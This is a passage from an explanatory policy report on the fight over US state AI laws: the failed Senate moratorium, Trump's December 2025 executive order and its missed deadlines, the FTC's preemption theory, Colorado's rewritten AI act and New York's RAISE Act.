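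The senators also voted on the ten-year version, so the result shows little about how many would have accepted five years. Both sponsors of the amendment wanted some kind of federal law. Blackburn wanted one that would override state laws while protecting children and privacy, and Cantwell said the vote would help senators work on a "new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The roll call doesn't show how many of the 99 would have supported preemption combined with federal rules, but Cruz and Blackburn surely would have.

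The defeat is better evidence about this particular policy. Its supporters had the backing of the White House's technology advisers and some of the world's richest companies, and they needed no Democratic votes. They still couldn't unite Republicans behind a ban on state AI laws that included no federal protections to replace them.

Republican leaders also couldn't risk losing a vote over AI. The Senate passed the full bill later that day only because Vance broke a 50–50 tie, according to the Congressional Record, so one more Republican defection would have defeated Trump's main legislative achievement. Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, voted against the bill. The House approved the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day without any limit on state AI laws, according to Inside Privacy. Less than a week later, Wiener announced his amendments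 to SB 53.

### The defense bill

After the vote, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the moratorium could be revived through another reconciliation bill or a bipartisan compromise, though it considered a compromise particularly unlikely. In November, supporters instead tried to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to be seen voting against the armed forces.

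The Byrd rule doesn't apply to the defense bill, so supporters no longer had to tie the freeze to broadband grants. Members also usually vote on the final text as a whole, which would have made it harder for a senator like Blackburn to strip out one provision. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so some Democrats would have to support it.

Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort, hoping to prevent rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On 18 November, Trump publicly supported them on Truth Social. He said AI investment was helping the American economy boom and warned that too much state regulation could "undermine this Growth Engine". He called for "one Federal Standard" and complained that some states were trying to build diversity ideology into AI models, according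 to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). He also warned that China would catch up without a single standard. Congress could act through the defense bill or a separate one, he wrote, according to MLex's *US President Trump calls for 'one Federal Standard' for AI regulation* (2025).

Trump was right that AI investment was adding to growth in 2025, though estimates of how much vary widely. His evidence that state regulation threatened this growth was weaker. The boom happened while states were passing AI laws, and it gives little sign that they were already holding the industry back. It doesn't prove that the laws were harmless, because the strictest rules he might have had in mind, such as SB 53, were not yet in force, and investors may have expected state regulation to be mild or Congress to override it.

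The post also didn't explain what the federal standard would require beyond protecting children and preventing censorship, so it left the summer's main objection unanswered. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Greene and Governor Sanders opposed the plan, as did Democrats, whose votes Scalise now needed. A 26 November letter to the leaders of both parties, published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), opposed using the defense bill to bring back "a sweeping moratorium".

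On 2 December, two weeks after Trump's post, Scalise gave up on attaching the provision to the defense bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn’t the best place" for it and that supporters were still looking at others, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Any other bill outside reconciliation would also have needed Democratic votes, though, and supporters hadn't offered Democrats a federal safety law in exchange for blocking the state ones.

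Negotiators released the final text of the defense bill on 7 December. The text of more than 3,000 pages included several provisions on AI and cybersecurity, but nothing to preempt state AI laws, MeriTalk reported. The next morning, Trump announced that he would sign an executive order to create "one rulebook" for AI, according to StateScoop. Executive Order 14365, which he signed later that week, again used BEAD money to pressure the states.

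## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. Cruz, whose moratorium the Senate had removed from the budget bill in July, stood beside him in the Oval Office. In the order, Trump made both of the usual arguments against oversight. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies could win only if they were "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He also complained that fifty sets of rules made compliance harder, particularly for startups, but gave no estimate of what any state law cost.

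Two of his complaints had less to do with growth. He wrote that some states were regulating beyond their borders, and that some were making companies build ideological bias into their models. His only example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might "force AI models to produce false results".

A draft that leaked in November had also criticized California's SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". The final order omitted these passages, which Bullock considered a small win for people who worry about such risks. He still thought the administration would probably target SB 53.

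Since a president can't cancel state laws, the order consists of instructions to federal officials. They missed all three deadlines that fell on 11 March 2026.

| Who | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed |
| Commerce Department | Deny leftover BEAD money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Missed |
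| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed, with a proposal on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the list |
| All agencies | Consider tying other grants to state AI laws | None | No known cuts by June 2026 |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law | None | Framework on 20 March |

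### Suing the states

The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force exists only to challenge state AI laws in court. The order suggests two legal theories and lets the Attorney General use others. One is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, which is hard to argue after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The other is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law, but few federal regulations deal with AI.

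Bullock also cites the apparent lack of private lawsuits as a reason for doubt. Companies could challenge a state law that was expensive to obey and plausibly preempted without the Justice Department's help, but in December 2025 he knew of none that had sued over the best-known state AI laws on preemption grounds.

The task force is supposed to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with Trump's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation. The biggest weakness of the plan to sue is that a law can be more burdensome than the president would like without being unconstitutional or preempted.

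Lawyers at Baker Botts, in *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*, expected the Commerce Department to identify objectionable state laws first and then refer them to the task force. But the order doesn't require the task force to wait, and the Justice Department went to court over Colorado's law without a published list from Commerce. California's SB 53 remained in force throughout 2026.

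### The list of "onerous" laws

The Commerce Department's list must at least include state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and those that make companies disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment. Officials may also name state laws that they think promote innovation.

The second category could include SB 53, because it requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. Courts give states more room to make companies disclose plain facts about their products. A developer's test results look like plain facts, while its opinion on whether a risk is catastrophic is closer to what the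 court protected. A First Amendment challenge to parts of SB 53 would therefore not be frivolous, although California would have a good defense of most of the law.

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the department had still not published the list six weeks after it was due. In September, states were still waiting to learn which of them would lose broadband money because of the list.

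An S&P Global article includes a prediction that Colorado's AI law and Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act were among the most likely to be on the list. The Illinois law dates from 2008 and covers data such as fingerprints and face scans, so the category of "AI laws" could be very broad. The article also cites a letter in which two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, name New York's frontier safety law as a target, arguing that it makes the state a "de facto national regulator".

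The list would have no legal force of its own and matters only because other parts of the order depend on it. The order doesn't define "onerous", and it would be hard to write a definition that covered California and Colorado but excluded every Republican state, since Utah, for example, has a disclosure law for generative AI. This difficulty may help explain the delay, though Axios offers a simpler reason, that officials had little time to devise novel policies that could survive in court.

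### Broadband money and other grants

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, has approved every state's plan for building networks. It expects these plans to leave $21 billion of the $42.45 billion unspent, partly because the Trump administration pushed states toward cheaper technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). That averages $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories, though their shares will differ widely. People have proposed spending the money on digital skills, better emergency call systems and farm technology. Officials call money for such purposes "non-deployment funds".

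Trump told the department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Federal law may not allow the department to withhold any of the funds for this reason. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told a House hearing in June 2026 that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The Supreme Court has let the federal government withhold highway money from states over the drinking age, but Congress had written that condition into law.

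The order requires officials to explain in their notice how differing state AI laws threaten broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. This requirement is meant to supply the missing connection between broadband and AI. Arielle Roth, who runs NTIA, told the same hearing that the two had a "symbiotic relationship". AI could increase demand for fast internet, but it is much harder to see how a Colorado rule about hiring software would prevent companies from building broadband networks there.

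Roth also said in June that the agency had made "no final decision" on the AI condition, and she promised guidance on the remaining funds "this summer". On 3 September NTIA announced that states could use some of the money to connect homes that earlier rounds had missed. It left everything else to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day the agency said this guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

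On 30 September six senators, among them the Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, were still asking for the BEAD non-deployment funds (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay holds up money for every state, including those with no AI laws that Trump objects to, so it also hurts his allies.

Another part of the order could affect far more money. Every federal agency has to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may refuse them to states with conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. A governor who signed would be suspending a law that the legislature had passed, and might not have the authority to do so. By June 2026 the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from any state over an AI law,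 according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### A national disclosure standard

The FCC regulates telephone, radio, television and cable companies. Once the Commerce Department publishes its list, the FCC's chairman has 90 days to start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order most directly threatens laws like SB 53, and it is the only part that could lead to a federal duty for developers without a new act of Congress.

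The FCC would need authority from Congress to write such a rule, and an AI model is neither a telephone company nor a broadcaster. The FCC previously tried to block state rules in 2017, when it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, and sought to bar states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court threw out that ban in 2019, reasoning that the FCC couldn't preempt state rules in an area where it had disclaimed the power to regulate.

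The FCC's chairman would therefore have to claim power over AI developers to override the states. The administration opposes AI regulation, but if a court upheld that claim, a later chairman could use the same power to write much stricter rules.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Trump told the FTC to explain when this prohibition preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The commission voted 2–0 for a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) and released it on 1 July, 112 days late. The public could comment until 31 July.

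The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the reasoning in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). AI companies tell customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to do what the user wants as accurately as possible, so customers reasonably expect this. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, is therefore deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. If a state law requires a company to violate Section 5, the federal law implicitly preempts it to the extent that they conflict.

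Ordinary AI mistakes don't count as deception under this theory, though a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen. The FTC's main example of a state law that might be preempted is Colorado's. The FTC argues that even after legislators revised it, the law could make developers liable for discrimination resulting from how customers use their products. Developers might then alter their models' outputs to protect themselves.

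The proposal also says a company can avoid deceiving customers by telling them what its system aims to do, provided the notice is prominent and later advertising doesn't contradict it. This weakens the case for preemption. Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and it adjusts the rankings to comply with a state discrimination law. If it clearly tells employers about the adjustment, it isn't deceiving them. It can obey both the state law and the ban on deception, so the two don't directly conflict.

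The FTC could fall back on arguing that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5 even when a company can comply with both. Arnold & Porter suggest that a state law could pressure developers to change their models in so many small ways that no notice could fully describe them, making hidden distortion more likely. This argument is cleverer, but it relies on the kind of preemption that Thomas and Gorsuch want the Supreme Court to abandon. The FTC would also need evidence that such undisclosed changes happen.

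### Can the executive branch displace a state law?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the FTC to withdraw the policy statement. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that neither a president nor the FTC can do what Congress has declined to do. On this view, a policy statement that discourages companies from obeying state laws bypasses Congress.

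EPIC also disputes the claim that complying with a state law could be deceptive, because a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. EPIC adds that discrimination by software can itself violate Section 5, as in the FTC's earlier case against Rite Aid. The FTC said the pharmacy chain's use of facial recognition caused substantial injury to customers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino customers.

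The administration's best reply is that the FTC would only be explaining how an existing statute applies to a new product, not displacing state law itself. On this view, Congress banned deceptive business practices decades ago, and under the Supremacy Clause that ban already overrides any state law that requires deception. Judges sometimes find that federal law preempts a state rule that Congress never mentioned, as the Supreme Court did in a case about airbags.

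This reply rebuts EPIC's broadest claim, since a federal statute can preempt state AI laws without naming them. EPIC also reads the proposal too broadly when it describes compliance itself as the offense, because the FTC is targeting undisclosed distortion. People applying for apartments may expect a landlord's software to follow discrimination law, but a landlord who bought the software to get the most accurate predictions might not know that the developer had changed them.

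But the reply only works against a state law that requires deception, and it's hard to find one. SB 53 doesn't dictate what developers' models say, and even the Colorado law allows honest disclosure. The airbag case depended on a binding federal rule, whereas the FTC's statement is only a view about how to apply a statute. The FTC also accepts that the act doesn't expressly preempt state law, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it for decades. So EPIC is probably right about the outcome for most state AI laws, even though parts of its argument go too far.

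The theory also has a First Amendment problem. To punish a company for "ideological" outputs, the FTC would have to decide which answers are accurate and which are ideological. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the commission that this would make the agency an arbiter of acceptable speech. EFF (2026) also warned that terms as vague as "ideological" would let officials informally pressure AI companies. The FTC could respond that it is policing misleading claims about products, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

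### The framework of March 2026

Trump told his advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt state AI laws conflicting with his policy. This is the only part of the order that aims at preemption by the body that clearly has the power to do it. The order makes three specific exceptions. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety
- computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms
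- how state governments buy and use AI

The order leaves room for other exceptions, but frontier safety laws are not among those it names. It says that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities, but it doesn't mention the severe accidents that SB 53 addresses.

These exceptions also apply only to the recommendation. Bullock points out that the task force could still sue over a child safety law and agencies could still withhold grants because of one. ABC News reports that White House officials have said they won't target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but a state would have to rely on their word. "Child safety" is also a flexible category, so legislators could rewrite many AI laws to focus on children.

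The White House released its framework on 20 March 2026. In it, the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that were inconsistent with its approach, and to pass protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. The four-page document was more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, according to Axios, so Congress still had to decide most of what the national law would contain.

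The framework has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it, and Congress had not passed it as of early December. A bill that satisfied the White House on preemption would have had difficulty winning the votes it needed from Senate Democrats.

### Legal force or caution?

The order has had very little legal effect. A year after Trump signed it, states with AI laws were still enforcing them. Axios reported in April that missed deadlines had raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through.

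Bullock expected the threat to grants to matter more than the lawsuits. He cited Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry's argument that smaller conservative states with many rural residents need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to do without it and keep their technology laws. Republican legislators also have political reasons to avoid a fight with Trump. White House officials have called legislators in Republican-led states, including Utah, to get them to change AI bills.

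The list may be more useful as a threat while it remains unpublished. Any state with an AI law could be on it, and a state would struggle to challenge a funding condition that doesn't exist yet. Publishing the list would reassure the states left off it and give the others something to sue over. This doesn't mean officials delayed it on purpose. Inaccurate reporting may have had a similar effect. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) complained that major outlets had wrongly reported that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws.

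The number of state bills gives little sign that the order has made legislators cautious. EPIC counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025 and about 1,400 in roughly the first half of 2026. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored a frontier safety bill in Illinois, dismissed the order, telling the Associated Press "we're pretty independent". But cautious legislators might introduce just as many bills and pass weaker ones. ABC News reports that state legislators have moved toward narrower AI laws, which suggests caution. Some of this shift began before the order, though, as governors had already vetoed or derailed broader bills, including SB 1047 in 2024.

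The timing of any retreat from state AI regulation would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the order works by legal force, states should retreat after a court ruling, a published list or the loss of a grant. If it works by making states cautious, they should retreat before any of these happen, and the states that expect the most leftover money should retreat furthest.

Party loyalty complicates the comparison, since Republican legislators may simply agree with Trump. A fairer test would compare Republican states that expect a lot of BEAD money with those that expect little. Hearing records, budget estimates attached to bills, and letters between governors and NTIA could also show whether anyone changed a bill because of the money. For companies, the evidence would be changes they made to their models or disclosures after July 2026 without any FTC case against them.

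California's recent dispute over a different set of BEAD conditions is the closest thing to a test so far. In October 2026, Newsom had to decide whether to accept $1.42 billion for building networks. Accepting it would prevent the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). Advocacy groups urged him to turn the money down.

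California accepted the BEAD funding but still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its rules requiring phone companies to serve everyone in their area, Neenan reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026). A letter from the state's utilities commission did not persuade NTIA, according to Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026).

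This suggests that rich Democratic states won't necessarily refuse federal money to protect their laws. But California contested the grant's terms while accepting the money, so such states may not give up their laws either. If the terms hold up, the administration will have used a grant to suspend the kind of state law that the FCC failed to ban. It could then try to use the $21 billion to suspend SB 53, though it would first have to publish the list.

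## Colorado: an AI law rewritten before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on how businesses use AI to make decisions about people. The law dealt with discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing, not with the catastrophic risks that California's SB 53 addresses. It was the only state law Trump cited as an example in his December 2025 executive order. Legislators replaced the law in May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect, and the new version drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

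### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. Such a decision significantly affected whether someone could get education, work, credit, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or what they paid. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as age, race, sex and disability.

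Suppose a nonbank online lender with 200 employees buys a credit model from a software company and uses it to decide on car loans. The software company would have had to tell the lender what kind of data it trained the model on, what the model's limits were, and how it tested for discrimination. The lender would have needed a risk management program and an assessment of the model's likely effects, repeated every year and after any major change. It would also have had to check every year that the model wasn't discriminating.

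Say this check found that the model rejected 30% of applicants over 60 but only 20% of younger applicants with similar repayment records. The gap alone wouldn't have violated the act, because the definition covered only unlawful differences. But if the lender concluded that the model had discriminated unlawfully, it would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general.

The lender would have had to tell applicants about the AI system before making a decision. It would also have had to give anyone it rejected the main reasons, including how much the model had contributed and where its data came from. Rejected applicants could have corrected wrong data and appealed the decision, with a human reviewing the appeal if technically feasible.

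Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Banks were exempt if their regulators already imposed equivalent rules on AI. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the yearly assessment if they didn't train the system on their own data and met a few other conditions. Small developers had no such exemption.

### The governor's doubts and the first delay

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". He hoped it would further a national conversation about AI, and he asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune" it before it took effect so that it would not hamper new technology in Colorado, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The act was not due to take effect until 1 February 2026.

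Business groups wrote to Polis a week later. They warned of harm to Colorado businesses, AI startups and the state's economic growth, and complained that legislators had not addressed most of their concerns (AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024)). In December 2024 the software trade group BSA (2024) proposed limiting the act to systems that companies had specifically designed or modified to make consequential decisions.

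Legislators tried and failed to amend the act in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which moved the start date to 30 June 2026 and left the act's duties unchanged.

### The lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026. Musk had earlier supported California's much stricter SB 1047. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* groups the company's claims under four constitutional theories:

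- the act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and favoring some viewpoints over others
- it burdened interstate commerce and regulated companies outside Colorado
- its key terms were too vague
- it violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection

JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI based its speech claim on the idea that developing an AI model is an "expressive act". That idea is easier to accept for a chatbot's answer about politics than for a credit score. The act exempted general chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless someone used them as a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The requirement that developers publish how they manage discrimination risks was more open to challenge because it made companies write about a contested subject.

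The commerce claim faced the same obstacle as similar challenges, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on California's pork law. xAI had a point about the vagueness of "historical discrimination", which the act didn't define, but the act did define the other terms xAI complained about, "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", at some length.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, four months after Trump ordered it to set up a task force for such cases. This was its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its announcement, the department relied on equal protection, a legal theory that Trump's order had not suggested. It objected that the act would require companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different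 races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

The objection to the diversity exemption was probably the strongest claim in the case, because the Supreme Court has become much more hostile to race-conscious policies since it ended them in college admissions in 2023. But the exemption covered only the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and a court could have struck it down and left the rest of the act in force. The objection to rules on unintentional effects has much wider implications. Congress wrote such a rule into federal employment law in 1991, so a court that accepted the department's argument would cast doubt on federal law too.

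On 27 April the court blocked enforcement of the act while the case was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The suit was still pending in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), although legislators had by then repealed the duties it challenged. Courts normally dismiss a case once the disputed law is gone, so xAI would probably have to challenge the new law to get a ruling on its arguments.

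In August, the Justice Department backed xAI in a second case, the company's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

### What the replacement kept and dropped

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic state senator who sponsored the 2024 act, and Senate President James Coleman introduced its replacement on 1 May 2026. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House had passed the 2024 act by only 41 to 22.

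The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk management program | Required for most deployers | Dropped |
| Yearly assessment of the system's effects | Required for most deployers | Dropped |
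| Yearly check for discrimination | Required for most deployers | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developer's information for deployers | Included how it tested for discrimination | Uses, training data, limits and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | Main reasons and the AI system's role | The decision and the AI system's role, within 30 days |
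| Correcting wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The lender in the example could now post a notice on its application page. If it rejected someone, it would have to describe the model's part in the decision and explain how the applicant could correct wrong data and request a human review. Federal law already requires lenders to explain refusals, and Colorado lets them use a single letter if it meets both sets of requirements.

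The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the model and must not simply defer to it. If the lender rejected 10,000 people a year, a tenth of them asked for a review, and each review cost $80 in staff time, the lender would spend $80,000 a year on reviews. The law doesn't define "commercially reasonable", so the lender might argue that this was too much for small loans.

The biggest change is that the lender no longer has to look for patterns in its model's decisions. A 65-year-old woman who is rejected can find out that the model used the wrong income and get it corrected. But if the model rejects 30% of people her age and 20% of younger applicants, she can't learn that from her own rejection, and the new law doesn't require anyone to calculate those rates.

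Discrimination itself is still illegal. The new law confirms that people can sue both the lender and the software company under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, with fault divided between them. It also voids contracts in which one company shifts liability for its own discrimination to the other. This gives both companies a reason to test the model voluntarily, but a weaker one than a legal duty would, because applicants who never see the pattern are less likely to sue.

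### Why legislators rewrote the law

Several of the pressures on Colorado's legislators came long before Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025.

| Date | Event | Timing relative to the order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Polis signs the act with reservations | Over 18 months before |
| 24 May 2024 | Business groups warn of economic harm | Over 18 months before |
| 18 December 2024 | BSA proposes a narrower act | Almost a year before |
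| Spring 2025 | Legislators fail to agree on amendments | About 7 months before |
| August 2025 | Legislators postpone the act | Over 3 months before |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues | 4 months after |
| 24 April 2026 | The Justice Department asks to join | Over 4 months after |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs the replacement | 5 months after |

Business opposition and Polis's own doubts therefore best explain why the act was in trouble at all. Some of the new text also resembles what industry wanted in 2024. Developers must now give deployers information only if they marketed, configured or licensed their software for consequential decisions, which is close to the limit BSA proposed.

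The cost argument had some merit because the 2024 act applied to ordinary employers, landlords and lenders. But it was weaker for the small businesses that opponents often mentioned, because the act already excused many small deployers from the most expensive duties. Larger deployers and small companies that develop AI software gained more from the rewrite.

The lawsuits may help explain why legislators reached a deal in 2026 after failing in 2025. Legislators removed the duty that xAI had attacked, and introduced the bill four days after the court blocked enforcement. But people were already trying to amend the act before xAI sued. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) interprets the suit as a sign of growing concern that those efforts would not succeed in time. The 30 June start date and the end of the regular session were also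 approaching. The court's order made the start date less urgent, so the litigation probably added to the pressure for a deal without being the main reason for it.

There is less evidence that the threat to federal funds mattered. When Polis signed the replacement, the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list of states that would lose broadband money. Legislators may have worried about losing the money anyway, especially since Trump had singled out their law. But Democrats controlled both chambers, and the near-unanimous votes suggest that legislators were dissatisfied with the 2024 act for reasons well beyond fear of Trump.

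If legislators hoped that repealing Colorado's 2024 rules would satisfy Washington, it didn't. The FTC's July 2026 proposal still targeted the state (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Reactions to the new law

Businesses still object to the costs and the timing. The attorney general must write detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, and held a hearing on a draft on 26 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed some revisions in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* but asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out. The attorney general's office had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber also complained, fairly, that the office had published no estimate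 of what the rules would cost. The same complaint applies equally to predictions that such laws will damage the state's economy.

The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay told the attorney general that the draft rules were a positive step but had gaps that deployers could use to evade responsibility, according to EPIC. Their concern is understandable, because companies no longer have to test for discrimination and the notices and reviews are most of what remains of the law.

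The new law also gives opponents of the state patchwork a better example than they had. California's own rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes how they differ. Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants, and a trained recruiter studies the ranking along with other evidence before deciding. California's rules don't apply, because a human is properly involved, but Colorado's probably do if the ranking affects who gets the job. California also exempts many small businesses, while Colorado has no size limit and covers nonprofits. A company hiring in both states has to work out which rules apply to the same software.

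Enforcement in Colorado may be light at first. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, though not if they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the law's first budget year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee.

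## New York, Illinois and Utah: state bills after the executive order

New York and Illinois added new AI laws while Colorado's legislators were cutting back theirs. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI safety law eight days after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and Illinois followed with a stricter one in July 2026. Democrats run both states. A similar bill in Republican-run Utah died after the White House objected to it.

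### How many state bills concern frontier safety

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, ABC News reports. Very few deal with catastrophic risks from the most capable models. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, counts "only a handful" per session out of thousands of AI-related bills. Even ten would be about 0.7% of the roughly 1,400 AI bills that EPIC counted in about the first half of 2026. Many of the others are about chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI, or deepfakes.

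By July 2026 three states had enacted frontier safety laws, and only Illinois had passed its law that year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The total number of state AI bills is therefore a poor measure of the rules a frontier developer faces, though it matters more to an ordinary company that uses AI for hiring or customer service.

### New York: the version the legislature passed

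New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored it. When Bores later ran for Congress, an AI industry campaign group spent money to defeat him.

This version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, than to the milder SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through a model committing serious crimes on its own. Developers also had to put safeguards in place before deployment and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first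 violation and $30 million for later ones.

The act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, even if they had no revenue. It also covered some cheaper models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing power cost more than $5 million.

### What Hochul changed

Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it in their next session, as New York governors often do. She signed the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

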